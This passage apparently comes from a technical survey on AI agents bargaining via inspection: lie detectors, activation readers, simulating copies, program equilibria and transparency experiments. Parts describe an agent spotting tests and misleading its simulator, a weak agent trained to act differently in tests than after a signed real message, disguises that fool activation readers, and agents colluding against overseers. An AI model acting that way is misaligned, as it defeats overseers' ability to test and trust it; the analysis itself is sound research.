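*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers don't yet have the examples needed to establish a detector's accuracy. A model told to lie may be playing a role, and a prompt may change what a model believes instead of making it lie. If B's owner convinces a weak B that it is strong, B is honest when it claims to be strong, and even a perfect lie detector would not flag the claim. A would have to test B's strength directly.

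### Readers that make the same mistakes

Using several readers helps less than it might seem, because they often make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of *φ*, they are worth about

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) · *φ*)

independent votes. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine were worth 2.2. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. On another set of sentences, the best judge alone scored 84.2% and the whole panel 77.7%. *SynthAVE* (2026) found that 21 judges labelling shopping data were worth about 2.6 votes. Their errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families.

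Even so, a second reader could help A with a disguised B. Suppose each reader has *s* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.4, and A offers 50 only if both label B "strong". The combined ratio is

(0.64 + 0.16*φ*) / (0.16 + 0.24*φ*)

If the two readers' errors are independent, the ratio is 4. At Kohli's correlation of 0.39, the ratio is about 2.8, which is still enough, and the chance of war falls to 12%. A second reader no longer helps once the correlation passes 0.74.

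The two readers' ordinary mistakes may not be that closely correlated, but B could design a disguise that fools both. Two Activation Oracles would be especially vulnerable, since both start as copies of B's model and may read the same activations. A would do better to combine an activation reader with a different kind of evidence, such as records of B's past work.

### Disagreement about how good a reader is

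Studies can disagree about whether a reader is improving. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that autoencoder descriptions became better during training at revealing facts the researchers already knew. But *how robust are natural language autoencoders* found that the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during the main stage of training, even as reconstruction improved. The second study used a smaller model and a fifth as much data. It also measured something different, since a description can reveal one important fact and still contain many false claims. A cannot get the *s* and *f* it needs from either measure.

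In the worked example, A loses more by trusting the labels too little than by trusting them too much. If *f* is really 0.2 but A thinks it is 0.4, A ignores the labels, gives up 2.8 on average and leaves the risk of war at 40%. If *f* is really 0.4 but A thinks it is 0.2, A acts on the labels and loses only 0.8, and the risk of war falls to 8%. B's developer therefore has a reason to persuade A that the reader works, whether or not it does.

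A and B could settle the question by testing the reader together on agents whose strength both sides know. If *s* is known to be 0.8 and *f* is really 0.2, testing about 40 weak agents would usually show that *f* is below the 0.36 that A can tolerate. But B's developer has no reason to reveal its best disguise during the test, so the measured *f* will probably be too low. A would need its own team to build disguised weak agents and measure *f* on those.

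## Predicting the other side by running copies of it

A can predict whether B will accept an offer by making the same offer to a copy of B. The copy must be genuine and have the same context as the B that is bargaining. This method doesn't need to be tested first on agents of known strength, as a probe or an autoencoder does.

### Finding a limit by repeated offers

In the worked example, one run is enough. A offers the copy 35, which a weak B accepts and a strong B refuses.

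If B's limit could be anywhere from 0 to 100, A can start in the middle and halve the range with each run. Suppose the limit is 43. The copy accepts 50, refuses 25, refuses 37.5 and accepts 43.75, so after four runs A knows the limit is between 37.5 and 43.75. Seven runs shrink the range to 100 / 2<sup>7</sup>, or about 0.8. A should make each offer to a fresh copy restored from the same saved state, because a copy that refuses 25 and is then offered more has learned that refusing leads to better offers.

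Seven runs are enough only if the copy always gives the same answer to the same offer. It may not, because its choice of words is partly random. If each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, all seven are right only 48% of the time. Making each offer to five copies and taking the majority answer raises this to 94%, but requires 35 runs.

A can't find a sharp limit by running more copies of B if B doesn't have one. Suppose a strong B accepts 45 about 27% of the time, 50 half the time and 55 about 73% of the time. A's best final offer is then about 54, and B still refuses it 31% of the time, even if A has measured these probabilities precisely. A can remove this risk only if it also knows the random numbers B will use, for example from a shared seed as in Token-DiFR.

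Missing context is a more serious problem, because a copy without B's prompt is in effect a different agent, with its own limit. If A has narrowed B's instructions down to eight possibilities, it needs 56 runs, and these may give eight different limits without showing which is B's. The copy also needs the conversation so far, because B might accept 50 after a polite exchange and refuse it after a threat.

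A copy of B that suspects a test can mislead A. For example, a weak copy might refuse everything below 50 to look strong, and A would get the same wrong answer however often it repeated the offer. A's best protection is to replay the real conversation to the copy up to the offer, so that the copy sees exactly what B will see. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, warn that it may become difficult to keep agents from telling a simulation from reality as AI grows more capable and the situations more complicated.

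### When only one side can afford the runs

Suppose A can run copies of B, but B lacks the resources to run copies of A. A can then offer B exactly its limit and keep the whole 20 that peace saves, whereas an equal split would give B 10. The single run at 35 is a perfect inspection, so A should pay up to 8 for it.

A bigger computing budget usually helps little. Seven runs locate a consistent B's limit to within one unit, and fourteen locate it to within a hundredth of a unit, so an opponent with a thousand times as much computing power would learn almost nothing more. The advantage is large only when a single run takes a great deal of computation or when B's answer depends on many circumstances.

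If B works for a day before answering each offer, seven runs in a row take a week. A can save time by making different offers to several copies at once. Each round of nine copies cuts the range to a tenth, so two rounds find the limit to within one unit in two days. But if B consists of 10,000 agents working together, one faithful run takes as much computing power as B uses to make the decision, and a smaller A may not have that much.

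The number of runs needed grows quickly for the agents Clifton worried about, whose willingness to fight has no short description. Ten yes-or-no circumstances make 1,024 combinations, and finding the limit in each would take 7,168 runs. This would be a serious obstacle in a long dispute that could develop in many ways. It matters less for a single final offer, because A has to test only the situation it is in.

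### How B can gain from being predictable

Running a copy of B shows what B will do, which may differ from what B's strength would justify. Suppose B's developer builds it to refuse anything below 51, whether it is strong or weak. A runs copies of B and finds this limit. A then offers 51, because that leaves it with 49, while fighting a B of unknown strength would bring it 48 on average. A weak B now gets 51 instead of 20, and A gets 49 instead of the 60 it averaged without inspection.

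The same design would be reckless if A couldn't run B, because A might offer 20 and start a fight. Simulation lets B count on A seeing the commitment. In a small game from Kovařík and colleagues, the simulator gets 2 in the only equilibrium without simulation. Allowing free simulation adds a second equilibrium in which the simulator gets only 1, even though simulating is optional.

A can defend itself by testing B's strength as well as B's answers to offers. If A knows that B is weak, it would rather fight than offer B 51, and B would then get only 20.

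### Paying to simulate

Kovařík and colleagues also ask when simulation helps both sides. In their main example, Alice has $100,000 and could let an AI from the company Bobble invest it. If the AI cooperates, Alice and Bobble split a $50,000 profit. If it cheats, Bobble takes all $150,000. Without simulation, Bobble would cheat, so Alice keeps the money in the bank.

Now suppose Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to run the AI and find out what it will do. If she always paid, Bobble would never cheat, so she could save the fee by trusting it blindly. But if she always did that, Bobble would cheat. In the equilibrium that involves simulation, Alice pays five-sixths of the time and otherwise trusts Bobble, which cheats 7% of the time. Alice gains $16,250 on average and Bobble gains $25,000.

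Repeating the calculation for other prices shows how the price affects this equilibrium:

| Price of simulation | How often Alice simulates | How often Bobble cheats | Alice's average gain | Bobble's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 5/6 | 1% | $23,750 | $25,000 |
| $7,000 | 5/6 | 7% | $16,250 | $25,000 |
| $15,000 | 5/6 | 15% | $6,250 | $25,000 |
| Over $20,000 | Never | Too often for Alice to invest | 0 | 0 |

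A lower simulation fee makes Bobble cheat less, because Alice would stop trusting blindly if her expected loss from doing so exceeded the fee. It doesn't make Alice simulate more often. Bobble gains the same amount at any fee Alice is willing to pay, but it loses all of that gain if the fee is too high, so it has good reason to make its AI easy to run.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that this generalises. If the only obstacle to cooperation is that one side doesn't trust the other, being able to simulate the untrusted side creates an equilibrium that is better for both, provided simulation uses few enough resources. The two sides may not reach that equilibrium, however. The Bobble game still has another in which Bobble usually cheats and Alice walks away without simulating.

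Simulation can also harm both sides. Suppose two partners could start a business that earns each of them 100, and the second partner would then protect its own share with a four-letter password. The first partner wouldn't try to guess the password, because there are 456,976 possibilities. But if the first partner could easily simulate the second, the simulation would reveal it. The second partner expects this and refuses to start the business. Similarly, a copy of B that reveals B's limit may also show A the weak point to attack.

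In a *zero-sum* game, where one side's gain is always the other's loss, only the simulator can benefit from simulation. Kovařík and colleagues also describe games in which both sides do best when simulating takes something off the simulator's payoff, but not enough to deter it from simulating. Taking nothing off would be unfair to one side, and taking off so much that no simulation happens would be unfair to the other.

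### Randomness the simulator can't predict

In the Bobble game, Alice learns exactly what the AI will do, even if it chooses at random. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) considers a simulator that learns only the probabilities. In rock-paper-scissors, the simulator might learn that a robot plays each move a third of the time, which doesn't help it beat the robot.

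This weaker kind of prediction can fail to create trust. Suppose Alice can lend Bob's robot $100,000. If the robot cooperates, each side gains $20,000, and if it cheats, Bob keeps the loan. Simulating the robot costs Alice $2,000. She would lend to a robot that cooperates at least 83.3% of the time, so Bob has no reason to submit one that cooperates much more often than that. But lending to a robot that cooperates 83.5% of the time earns Alice only $200 on average, which doesn't cover the cost of simulating it, so she doesn't simulate. Bob then has no reason to submit a robot that cooperates, so Alice doesn't lend.

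Kovařík and colleagues prove that in any game where the simulated side sees the simulator's move before acting, learning the probabilities can't create an equilibrium that is better for both sides. B is in this position because it sees A's offer before it answers. The theorem assumes that the simulator already knows the other side's payoffs, so A could still gain by learning whether B is strong. But the proof relies on the same idea as B's refusal of anything below 51, which is that the side that moves second can hold the simulator to roughly what it would get without a deal.

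A smaller deal can restore trust. Suppose Alice can also choose a safer arrangement where each side gains $10,000 if the robot cooperates and Alice loses only $25,000 if it cheats. If the robot cooperates less than about 88% of the time, Alice prefers the safer arrangement, which earns Bob less. Bob therefore has a reason to keep the robot's cooperation rate at about 88%. At that rate, the full loan earns Alice about $5,900 on average, which is enough to pay for the simulation, and both sides can profit. A and B could use the same approach by splitting a large agreement into stages.

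Predicting only probabilities also helps when the two sides must both trust each other and coordinate on one of several deals. It also allows some privacy, since a randomly generated password stays secret. There is probably no quick way to tell in general whether simulation will help, because Kovařík and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, and nobody knows a fast general method for such problems.

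### When each side simulates the other

If A decides by running B, and B decides by running A, neither program ever finishes. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this for the prisoner's dilemma with a program that cooperates with a small probability ε and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the opponent's move. DiGiovanni and Clifton later extended this program.

When two such programs meet, one of the nested copies eventually cooperates without running a simulation. The copy simulating it then cooperates too, and so on up to the real programs. If ε is 1%, a chain contains 99 simulations on average. With the earlier payoffs of 3 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection, a program that defects with probability *q* gains *q* directly but loses 3(1 − ε)*q* because the other program copies it, so defecting leaves it worse off when ε is small. Oesterheld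 compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

This program responds to behaviour, so it isn't fragile like the identical-copy program. Judging a program by its text can also be easy to exploit. In the interview *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which some programs searched their opponents' text for particular words. He thinks the winner contained those words and defected anyway. A program can also look for a mathematical proof of what its opponent will do. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) treat simulation and proof search as closely related, because a completed simulation is a proof of how a program behaves.

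Oesterheld's method stops working with three or more players. If each program runs both of the others, the simulations multiply faster than the random stops can end them. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) shows that if ε is 1%, the process has about a 1% chance of finishing. Each program could run one randomly chosen opponent instead, but this fails in games where a punisher has to know who cheated first, because a player who appears to be cheating in a simulation may only be punishing someone else.

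Cooper and colleagues fix this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program counts the numbers that come before the first one below ε. If the count is zero, the program acts immediately. If the count is, for example, three, it runs the other programs on versions of the list with the first one, two or three numbers removed. These copies have lower counts, so the process must end. As in DiGiovanni and Clifton's program, the copies can't detect how many levels of simulation are above them.

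With a shared list and a small enough ε, these programs can sustain any outcome that a joint plan could produce, as long as each player gets more than the others could hold it down to. The simulations still multiply at each level, but many are duplicates, so storing and reusing results keeps the average running time manageable. Without this reuse, the average is infinite for small ε, even though every individual run ends.

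Without a shared list of random numbers, programs that simulate each other cannot achieve some outcomes. Cooper and colleagues imagine three pirates dividing 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A lone defector gets 14 and the others get nothing, but if two pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets 9. Two pirates must therefore act together to punish a defector. When they simulate independently, one often detects cheating that the other misses. One pirate can then defect three-quarters of the time and average at least 10.66 pieces, more than the 10 from full cooperation. Cooper and colleagues prove that programs that learn about each other only by simulation cannot sustain full cooperation in this game without shared randomness.

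Shared randomness matters less when each player's action adds a fixed amount to everyone's payoff, whatever the others do, as in the prisoner's dilemma above. A and B could also easily create a shared list. Each would publish a hash of its own random numbers, and then both would reveal and combine the numbers.

Running an opponent more than once can also prevent cheating. Suppose player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2. Sending doubles it to $6, and player 2 can either return $4 or keep everything. If player 2 cheats with probability *q*, and player 1 sends the money only when a simulation shows player 2 being fair, player 2's average payoff is

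(1 − *q*) · (2 + 4*q*)

Cheating 10% of the time raises player 2's payoff from 2 to 2.16. If player 1 requires player 2's program to play fair in two separate runs, the first factor becomes (1 − *q*)², and the same cheating rate lowers the payoff to 1.94. Player 2 then can't gain from cheating at any rate. A second run is therefore useful to A even when the first looks reassuring. Player 2's program can return the money without simulating anyone, so there is no infinite regress of simulations.

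### Watching the same simulation together

*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes agents that share a device that simulates both of them and shows each the same result. A single simulation doesn't help them cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. Agents that have watched one know they are real, so they defect, and the simulated agents have no reason to cooperate either.

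Cooperation becomes possible when the simulated agents have the same simulation device. The device refuses each request for a simulation with a small probability, such as 1%, so the process eventually ends. An agent that has watched 40 simulations can't tell whether it is real or is itself in a simulation that another pair is watching. If it is in a simulation and defects, the agents watching will see this and may defect in response. Kovarik and colleagues prove that this is strategically equivalent to playing the game repeatedly with no fixed end. Both agents can therefore follow a strategy of cooperating if every simulation they watched showed cooperation, and defecting otherwise.

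The same threat can support unfair deals. One agent could demand the right to defect against a cooperating partner whenever the number of simulations is divisible by ten. With the payoffs above, the partner would average about 2.7, which is less than 3 but better than the 1 it gets if cooperation collapses. Joint simulation therefore doesn't settle how A and B should divide the gains from cooperation.

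A publicly known limit on the number of simulations can also destroy cooperation. An agent that has watched the maximum number knows it isn't being simulated, so it defects. Agents one level down can expect this, which gives them less reason to cooperate, and the same reasoning repeats at each level below. Raising the chance of random refusal saves computing power without creating this problem. In the same prisoner's dilemma, cooperation remains an equilibrium even if the device refuses two-thirds of the time and runs an average of half a simulation.

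### Forecasting B from its past games

A may be able to predict B without having a copy of it. *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling* tests this on 91 agents that students built for a hackathon in December 2025. All used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash or Flash-Lite, but they had different prompts, control programs and fixed rules. In one game, the agents divided a sum of money that could lose value with delay. In the other, they haggled over the price of an item.

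The predictor learned from about 197,000 decisions by agents based on 13 other language models. It then received a few complete games by a new agent and predicted that agent's moves in other games. It used the offers, the text, and the activations of the small language model that read each conversation, but not that model's own guess about the next move.

With 16 past games, adding these activations raised the AUC for predicting whether an agent would accept an offer by about 4 percentage points. AUC is the chance that the predictor scores a randomly chosen accepted offer higher than a randomly chosen refused one. In the money-dividing game, the activations also reduced the error in predicting the agent's next proposal by 14%. The full method worked better than showing the same games to a large language model and asking it for a prediction.

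A predictor based on B's past games forecasts B's next move, not its limit, but A could estimate the limit by testing offers of 20, 30, 40 and 50 to see where acceptance becomes likely. This estimate would be less reliable than running a copy of B, because the past games may contain few offers near B's limit and B may now have different instructions. Still, refusing inspection would not protect B if its earlier negotiations are public.

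*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why past behaviour can mislead. Agents that are still learning may have changed since the games took place. Each agent is also trying to predict the other, so B's behaviour depends partly on what it thinks A expects. To predict B from its weights, A would have to run them, because they are too numerous to give to A's model as input and have no clear meaning to another network.

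### Limits on queries and computing power

B can restrict how many offers A makes to its copies. If B's limit could be anywhere from 0 to 100, A can use three runs to narrow it to a range of 12.5. But if B can only be strong or weak, A can learn which from a single run at 35. A cap on runs therefore protects B only when A starts with many possibilities, and even then A can combine the answers with a forecast from past games.

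Restricting which offers A can test may be better. If A can test only offers of 50 or more, both types of B accept, so A learns that 50 would secure peace without learning whether B would take 20.

The two sides could also agree to use equal amounts of computing power, but this may favour the side with the larger model. If B's model takes ten times as much computing power to run as A's, B can run A's model ten times for every time A runs B's. Allowing each side the same number of runs is fairer. Since the first few runs reveal the most, the limit has to be very low to have much effect.

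Neither rule stops A from using what it learns, so B still needs A to commit to terms before the runs begin. The copies should also stay in a sealed environment that counts the runs and records each offer, because if A can take the weights away, it can make the copies as many offers as it likes.

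## Partial and full access to the other side's decision procedure

With a copy of B, A can try offers and see how B responds. If A can read B's whole program, A may be able to prove how B will respond without running it. Theorists have worked out what happens when both sides do this and, more recently, when each sees only part of the other. Most of this work uses the prisoner's dilemma. In the version described earlier, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0.

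### Cooperating only on proof

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies FairBot, which is more flexible than a program that cooperates only with identical copies of itself. FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise.

No opponent can exploit FairBot, because it cooperates only after proving that the other program will cooperate with it, and a sound proof system proves only true statements.

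It is less obvious what two FairBots do when they meet. Each needs a proof about the other, whose choice depends on a proof about the first. Mutual defection would seem just as consistent as mutual cooperation. In fact they cooperate, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. It applies when a proof system can show that a certain statement would be true if it were provable. The system can then prove the statement itself. The argument for two FairBots goes like this:

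1. Let S be the statement "both programs cooperate".
2. Suppose S has a proof. Each FairBot would then find a proof that the other cooperates, so both would cooperate and S would be true.
3. Step 2 follows from the text of the two programs, so the proof system can establish it: if S is provable, S is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove S.
5. Both searches find this proof, and both programs cooperate.

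Step 3 works because a proof of cooperation would cause the cooperation. For a false statement such as 0 = 1, a consistent system can't prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1", since Löb's theorem would then let it prove that 0 = 1.

The same logic can produce defection. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. Two CupodBots defect against each other, because a proof of defection would cause defection, even though their rule sounds more trusting than FairBot's. Duclaux and colleagues solved an open problem by showing that when CupodBot meets a FairBot with a limit on proof length, FairBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, so CupodBot gets the worst possible payoff. A developer who wants an agent to seem generous should be careful about which action it takes when it can't prove anything.

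Two FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages. But FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could get 4 instead of 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that the other program would defect against one that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against unconditional cooperators. Its extra check needs stronger axioms because, to show that FairBot defects against a constant defector, PrudentBot must prove that FairBot's search fails. That requires assuming that FairBot's proof system contains no contradictions, which a consistent system of this kind can't prove about itself.

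### How long the proofs must be

Real programs can't search for proofs forever. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) extends the argument to programs that consider only proofs up to a certain length. Two such FairBots still cooperate if the limit is high enough, but according to Levine's *Math for AI Safety* (2026), how high is an open problem.

The limit could matter even more for PrudentBot. Duclaux and colleagues found that whether two PrudentBots with limited searches cooperate depends on an unsolved question in logic. Each must prove that a search fails, and that proof may be longer than its search limit allows.

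Running these searches would take far too much computing power, so Duclaux and colleagues proved what the programs would do and had a computer check the proofs. AI agents wrote most of the 159,000 lines this required.

B could rely on a proof instead of trusting A's promise. It could admit inspectors only after proving that A's program will give a strong B the promised 60 and leave B's weak point alone. But these results concern programs a few lines long, and much work remains before they could apply to large neural networks.

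### Beliefs in place of code

Usually each side can see only part of the other. A might be able to question B's model without seeing its weights, or know only which company made it. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a *belief* instead of the other's code. A belief lists the programs the other side might be running, with a probability for each. The belief depends on the program the other side is actually running, but different programs can produce the same belief.

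They adapt FairBot to this setting. For each program on the list, the new version looks for a proof that the program would cooperate if it knew exactly whom it was facing. It then adds up the probabilities of the programs that pass this check and cooperates if the total reaches a set level, the *caution parameter*. If the total is 0.85, it cooperates when the caution parameter is 0.8 and defects when it is 0.9. Unlike FairBot, this version can be exploited, because its opponent may be one of the programs that failed the check.

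### When inspection changes nothing

Partial access can also be worthless. Duclaux and colleagues define a player as having *undetectable deviations* if, for any action, it can always switch to a program that takes that action but looks the same to the other side. They prove that if both players can do this, inspection adds no new stable outcomes. The result covers equilibria in which neither player chooses its program at random.

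To prove this, suppose B is cooperating but would gain by defecting. B's developer can replace the program with one that defects but that A cannot distinguish from the original. A then acts as before and B gains, so the original outcome was not stable. If A's developer can do the same, the only stable outcomes are those that were already stable without inspection. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

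A needs an inspection whose result changes when B's behaviour does. Inspecting all of B's weights is therefore not enough if B's prompt, which also affects its behaviour, stays hidden. A much narrower inspection could support a deal if it covered everything that determines whether B keeps its promise.

The theorem covers games in which both sides know the payoffs, but similar reasoning applies to a bluff. Suppose A can only make test offers to a copy of B. A strong B refuses anything below 50. The developer of a weak B can train it to refuse the same offers in tests, and to accept 20 only after receiving a message signed with A's official key, which the tests don't include. Strong and weak Bs then give identical answers in the tests, so a refusal has an *s*/*f* ratio of 1, below the 2.25 that A needs to raise its offer. A should ignore the tests and offer 20, and the risk of war stays at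 40%.

Duclaux and colleagues point out that testing can deter this kind of cheating only if an agent can't tell a test from the real situation. Claude models often show signs of suspecting a test, so A can't assume that B won't be able to tell the difference. Tests that require B to complete a hard task avoid this problem.

### An experiment with eight programs

Duclaux and colleagues compared eight programs in a prisoner's dilemma to find out how much access is enough. Each player got 2 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 3 and the other player lost 1.

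| Program | When it cooperates |
|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Always |
| DefectBot | Never |
| TitForTatBot | If the other would cooperate with CooperateBot |
| DBot | Unless the other would cooperate with DefectBot |
| OBot | If the other would cooperate with both CooperateBot and DefectBot |
| EBot | If the other would defect against DefectBot, and would cooperate with CooperateBot or with EBot |
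| DupocBot | If it finds a proof that the other will cooperate (FairBot with a limit on proof length) |
| CupodBot | Unless it finds a proof that the other will defect |

With full access, some equilibria are fully cooperative, others consist entirely of defection, and in one both sides cooperate about 61% of the time. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations in which programs that earned more became more common, to see which equilibrium would emerge. Every population ended in full cooperation. DupocBot appears in every fully cooperative equilibrium, and the other seven programs cannot invade a population made up only of DupocBots, because none of them can earn more against DupocBot than it earns against itself.

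Duclaux and colleagues then restricted what the programs could see, using two kinds of signal. Behavioural signals depend on how similarly two programs act against various opponents, and syntactic signals depend on how similar their code is. The *transparency level* is the fraction of the uncertainty about the other side's program that is removed by a signal, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

Cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency increased. With behavioural signals and a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection, but at 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium existed and every simulated population reached it. More cautious programs needed more transparency to cooperate. At a caution of 0.5, the threshold was 0.14 for behavioural signals and 0.07 for syntactic ones. At a caution of 1, cooperation required full transparency.

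If real agents had thresholds like this, a small cut in access could end cooperation completely. But the jump may be so sharp partly because all the programs in a run had the same caution level, and a mixed population might change more gradually. The sharp jump also depends on an assumption about proof length, which is an unsolved question. Under the opposite assumption, full cooperation still emerges at high transparency, but without a single threshold.

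A shouldn't treat 0.48 as a target for its own inspection, because the figure measures how well a signal distinguishes eight known programs, and A can't list every program B might be running. Both players in the experiment also know all the payoffs, so neither has a reservation value to hide. The experiment bears on whether A and B can trust each other's promises, but not on whether A can tell if B's bargaining position is strong or weak. More cooperation also isn't always good, since the study's main concern is AI agents that collude against their overseers.

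### Players made of numbers

Developers train neural networks by adjusting their weights gradually. Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, study a simple game that works this way. Each player *i* chooses a number *θ*<sub>i</sub>, and its probability of cooperating depends on both players' numbers:

*p*<sub>i</sub> = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*θ*<sub>i</sub> + *γθ*<sub>j</sub>)</sup>)

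Here *θ*<sub>j</sub> is the other player's number, and *γ* measures how strongly a player responds to it. If *γ* is 0, the players can't see each other. Both players start near *θ* = 0, where each cooperates half the time, and repeatedly adjust their own numbers to raise their own payoffs. They move towards cooperation if *γ* exceeds

*γ*\* = (*T* + *P* − *R* − *S*) / (*R* + *T* − *P* − *S*)

where *R* is the payoff for mutual cooperation, *P* for mutual defection, *T* for defecting alone and *S* for cooperating alone. With payoffs of 3, 1, 4 and 0, the threshold is 2/6, or one-third. The reason is simple. Cooperating costs a player 1 whatever the other does, while the other's cooperation is worth 3 to it. It therefore pays to cooperate more if the other responds at least a third as strongly.

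This condition covers only the direction in which the players first move. The point they reach may not be an equilibrium, so Todorov and colleagues separately check whether it is.

In another version, a small neural network helps determine each player's behaviour, and training can also change how strongly the players respond to each other. Training led to cooperation when the strength of this response started well above the threshold, but not reliably when it started at zero, even though the model could represent cooperation. Two developers who train their agents only for profit might therefore miss a cooperative outcome that full access makes possible.

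The model still differs greatly from the inspection of real weights. Each player chooses a single number and sees the other's number perfectly. In the basic version, the rules also fix how strongly the players respond to each other, whereas B's developer could build an agent that ignores what it learns about A.

### A single measure of similarity

Full access is also awkward for neural networks because at least one of them would have to process a model as large as itself. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) replaces the other player's program with a single number that measures how differently the two agents make the decision at hand.

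In its main example, each player chooses a threshold and cooperates if the difference it observes is no greater than that threshold. The observed difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random amount between 0 and 1. If both choose a threshold of 1, both always cooperate and each gets a payoff of 3. Suppose one player lowers its threshold to 0.9. The gap is now 0.1, so this player defects 20% of the time and the other defects 10% of the time. The first player gains 0.2 from its own defections and loses 0.3 from the other's, which leaves it with 2.9. The other player's defection rate rises half as much as the first player's, and in this game any ratio above a third makes lowering the threshold unprofitable.

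One number can support every outcome that full access can, given a suitable measure of difference. In symmetric games like this one, natural measures also make the best equilibrium unique and give both players the same payoff. A and B's dispute isn't symmetric, because they differ in strength and each wants a larger share of the same prize.

Learning to cooperate is again harder than the theory implies. Randomly initialised networks usually learned to defect. Networks reached partial cooperation only when they were first trained to cooperate with copies of themselves and defect against random opponents.

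Language models respond to measures of similarity. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, told nine models how similar they were to the other player in a prisoner's dilemma, on a scale from 0% to 100%. When the prompt didn't mention similarity, all but GPT-4o defected almost every time. Six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated once the score reached a threshold between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but stopped cooperating at higher scores. Each figure comes from only ten responses.

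The models were poor at judging whether a score meant anything. In one test, Kundu and colleagues told the models that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 still cooperated when the score was high. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B mostly ignored it, but they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when it reached 100%. Some models cooperated after learning only that a score existed but was unavailable.

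Letting the models measure similarity themselves doesn't solve this. After reading another model's answers and reasoning, they usually rated it as highly similar to themselves, even on difficult exam questions where their answers often differed. B could therefore exploit A with a high but meaningless score. A should accept only a score that it can check and that would fall if B's behaviour in the actual dispute changed.

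### Demands that clash

Even full access doesn't determine which deal the two sides reach. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) describes several kinds of program that cooperate with copies of themselves, but two developers might choose different kinds. Full access also creates many equilibria, including some that are much worse for the players than those of the original game.

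The problem is more serious when each side prefers a different deal. Two programs can then make incompatible demands, like the commitment devices that required 55 and 65 for a strong B. This can happen even when each program reads the other perfectly, because each developer had to choose a program before seeing the other's.

Rational developers can make this mistake. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives the example of two AI assistants arranging a meeting between their owners. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first owner and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 and 3, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both owners get 0. Each owner thinks the other's assistant will probably give way to a firm demand, so each submits a program that always demands their own favourite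 slot, and both get 0.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed a partial remedy called a *safe Pareto improvement*. The two sides change their instructions so that, whatever would otherwise have happened, neither ends up worse off and in some cases at least one does better. For example, they could replace a war with a lottery in which each side has the same chance of winning the prize as it would have had in the war. A strong B would then expect 60 instead of 50, and A would expect 40 instead of 30.

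Replacing every fight with a lottery isn't enough, because that can change how the sides bargain. In the original example, a weak B accepts 20 because a fight would bring it only 20. If refusing led to a lottery with a 30% chance of winning, B would refuse, and A would expect 70 instead of 80.

DiGiovanni and colleagues use the fact that programs can read each other to get around this. Each side keeps its usual program and adds a *renegotiation* step. The new program first works out what the two usual programs would do. If the result would be wasteful and both sides have named the same improvement, they carry out that improvement. Otherwise, they do what they would have done without the step. In the meeting example, the improvement could be slot 3 whenever the demands clash. Each owner does at least as well by adding this step, provided the owner is certain that the other side's program won't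 punish the addition.

The two sides must still choose the same improvement, which could restart the original argument. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program submit a list of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on the other side's program. A rule agreed in advance then selects an outcome that appears on both lists. They argue that each side can expect to do at least as well as in the efficient outcome it likes least, where an outcome is efficient if neither side can do better without hurting the other. In the meeting example, this guarantees each owner at least 1 instead of 0.

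The guarantee is worth nothing to A and a strong B because each can already get as much by fighting as from the worst deal it would accept, which is 50 for B and 30 for A. The guarantee helps when a fight is worse than giving in completely. If each side's losses from fighting were 80, a strong B would expect a net result of −20 and A would expect −40, and the guarantee would raise both to at least 0.

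The argument also has a gap, because when A adds outcomes to its list, B might gain by removing some from its own. A repair looks possible but is not yet proven. The scheme assumes that each side knows all the payoffs, can read the other's program exactly and can recognise a renegotiation program.

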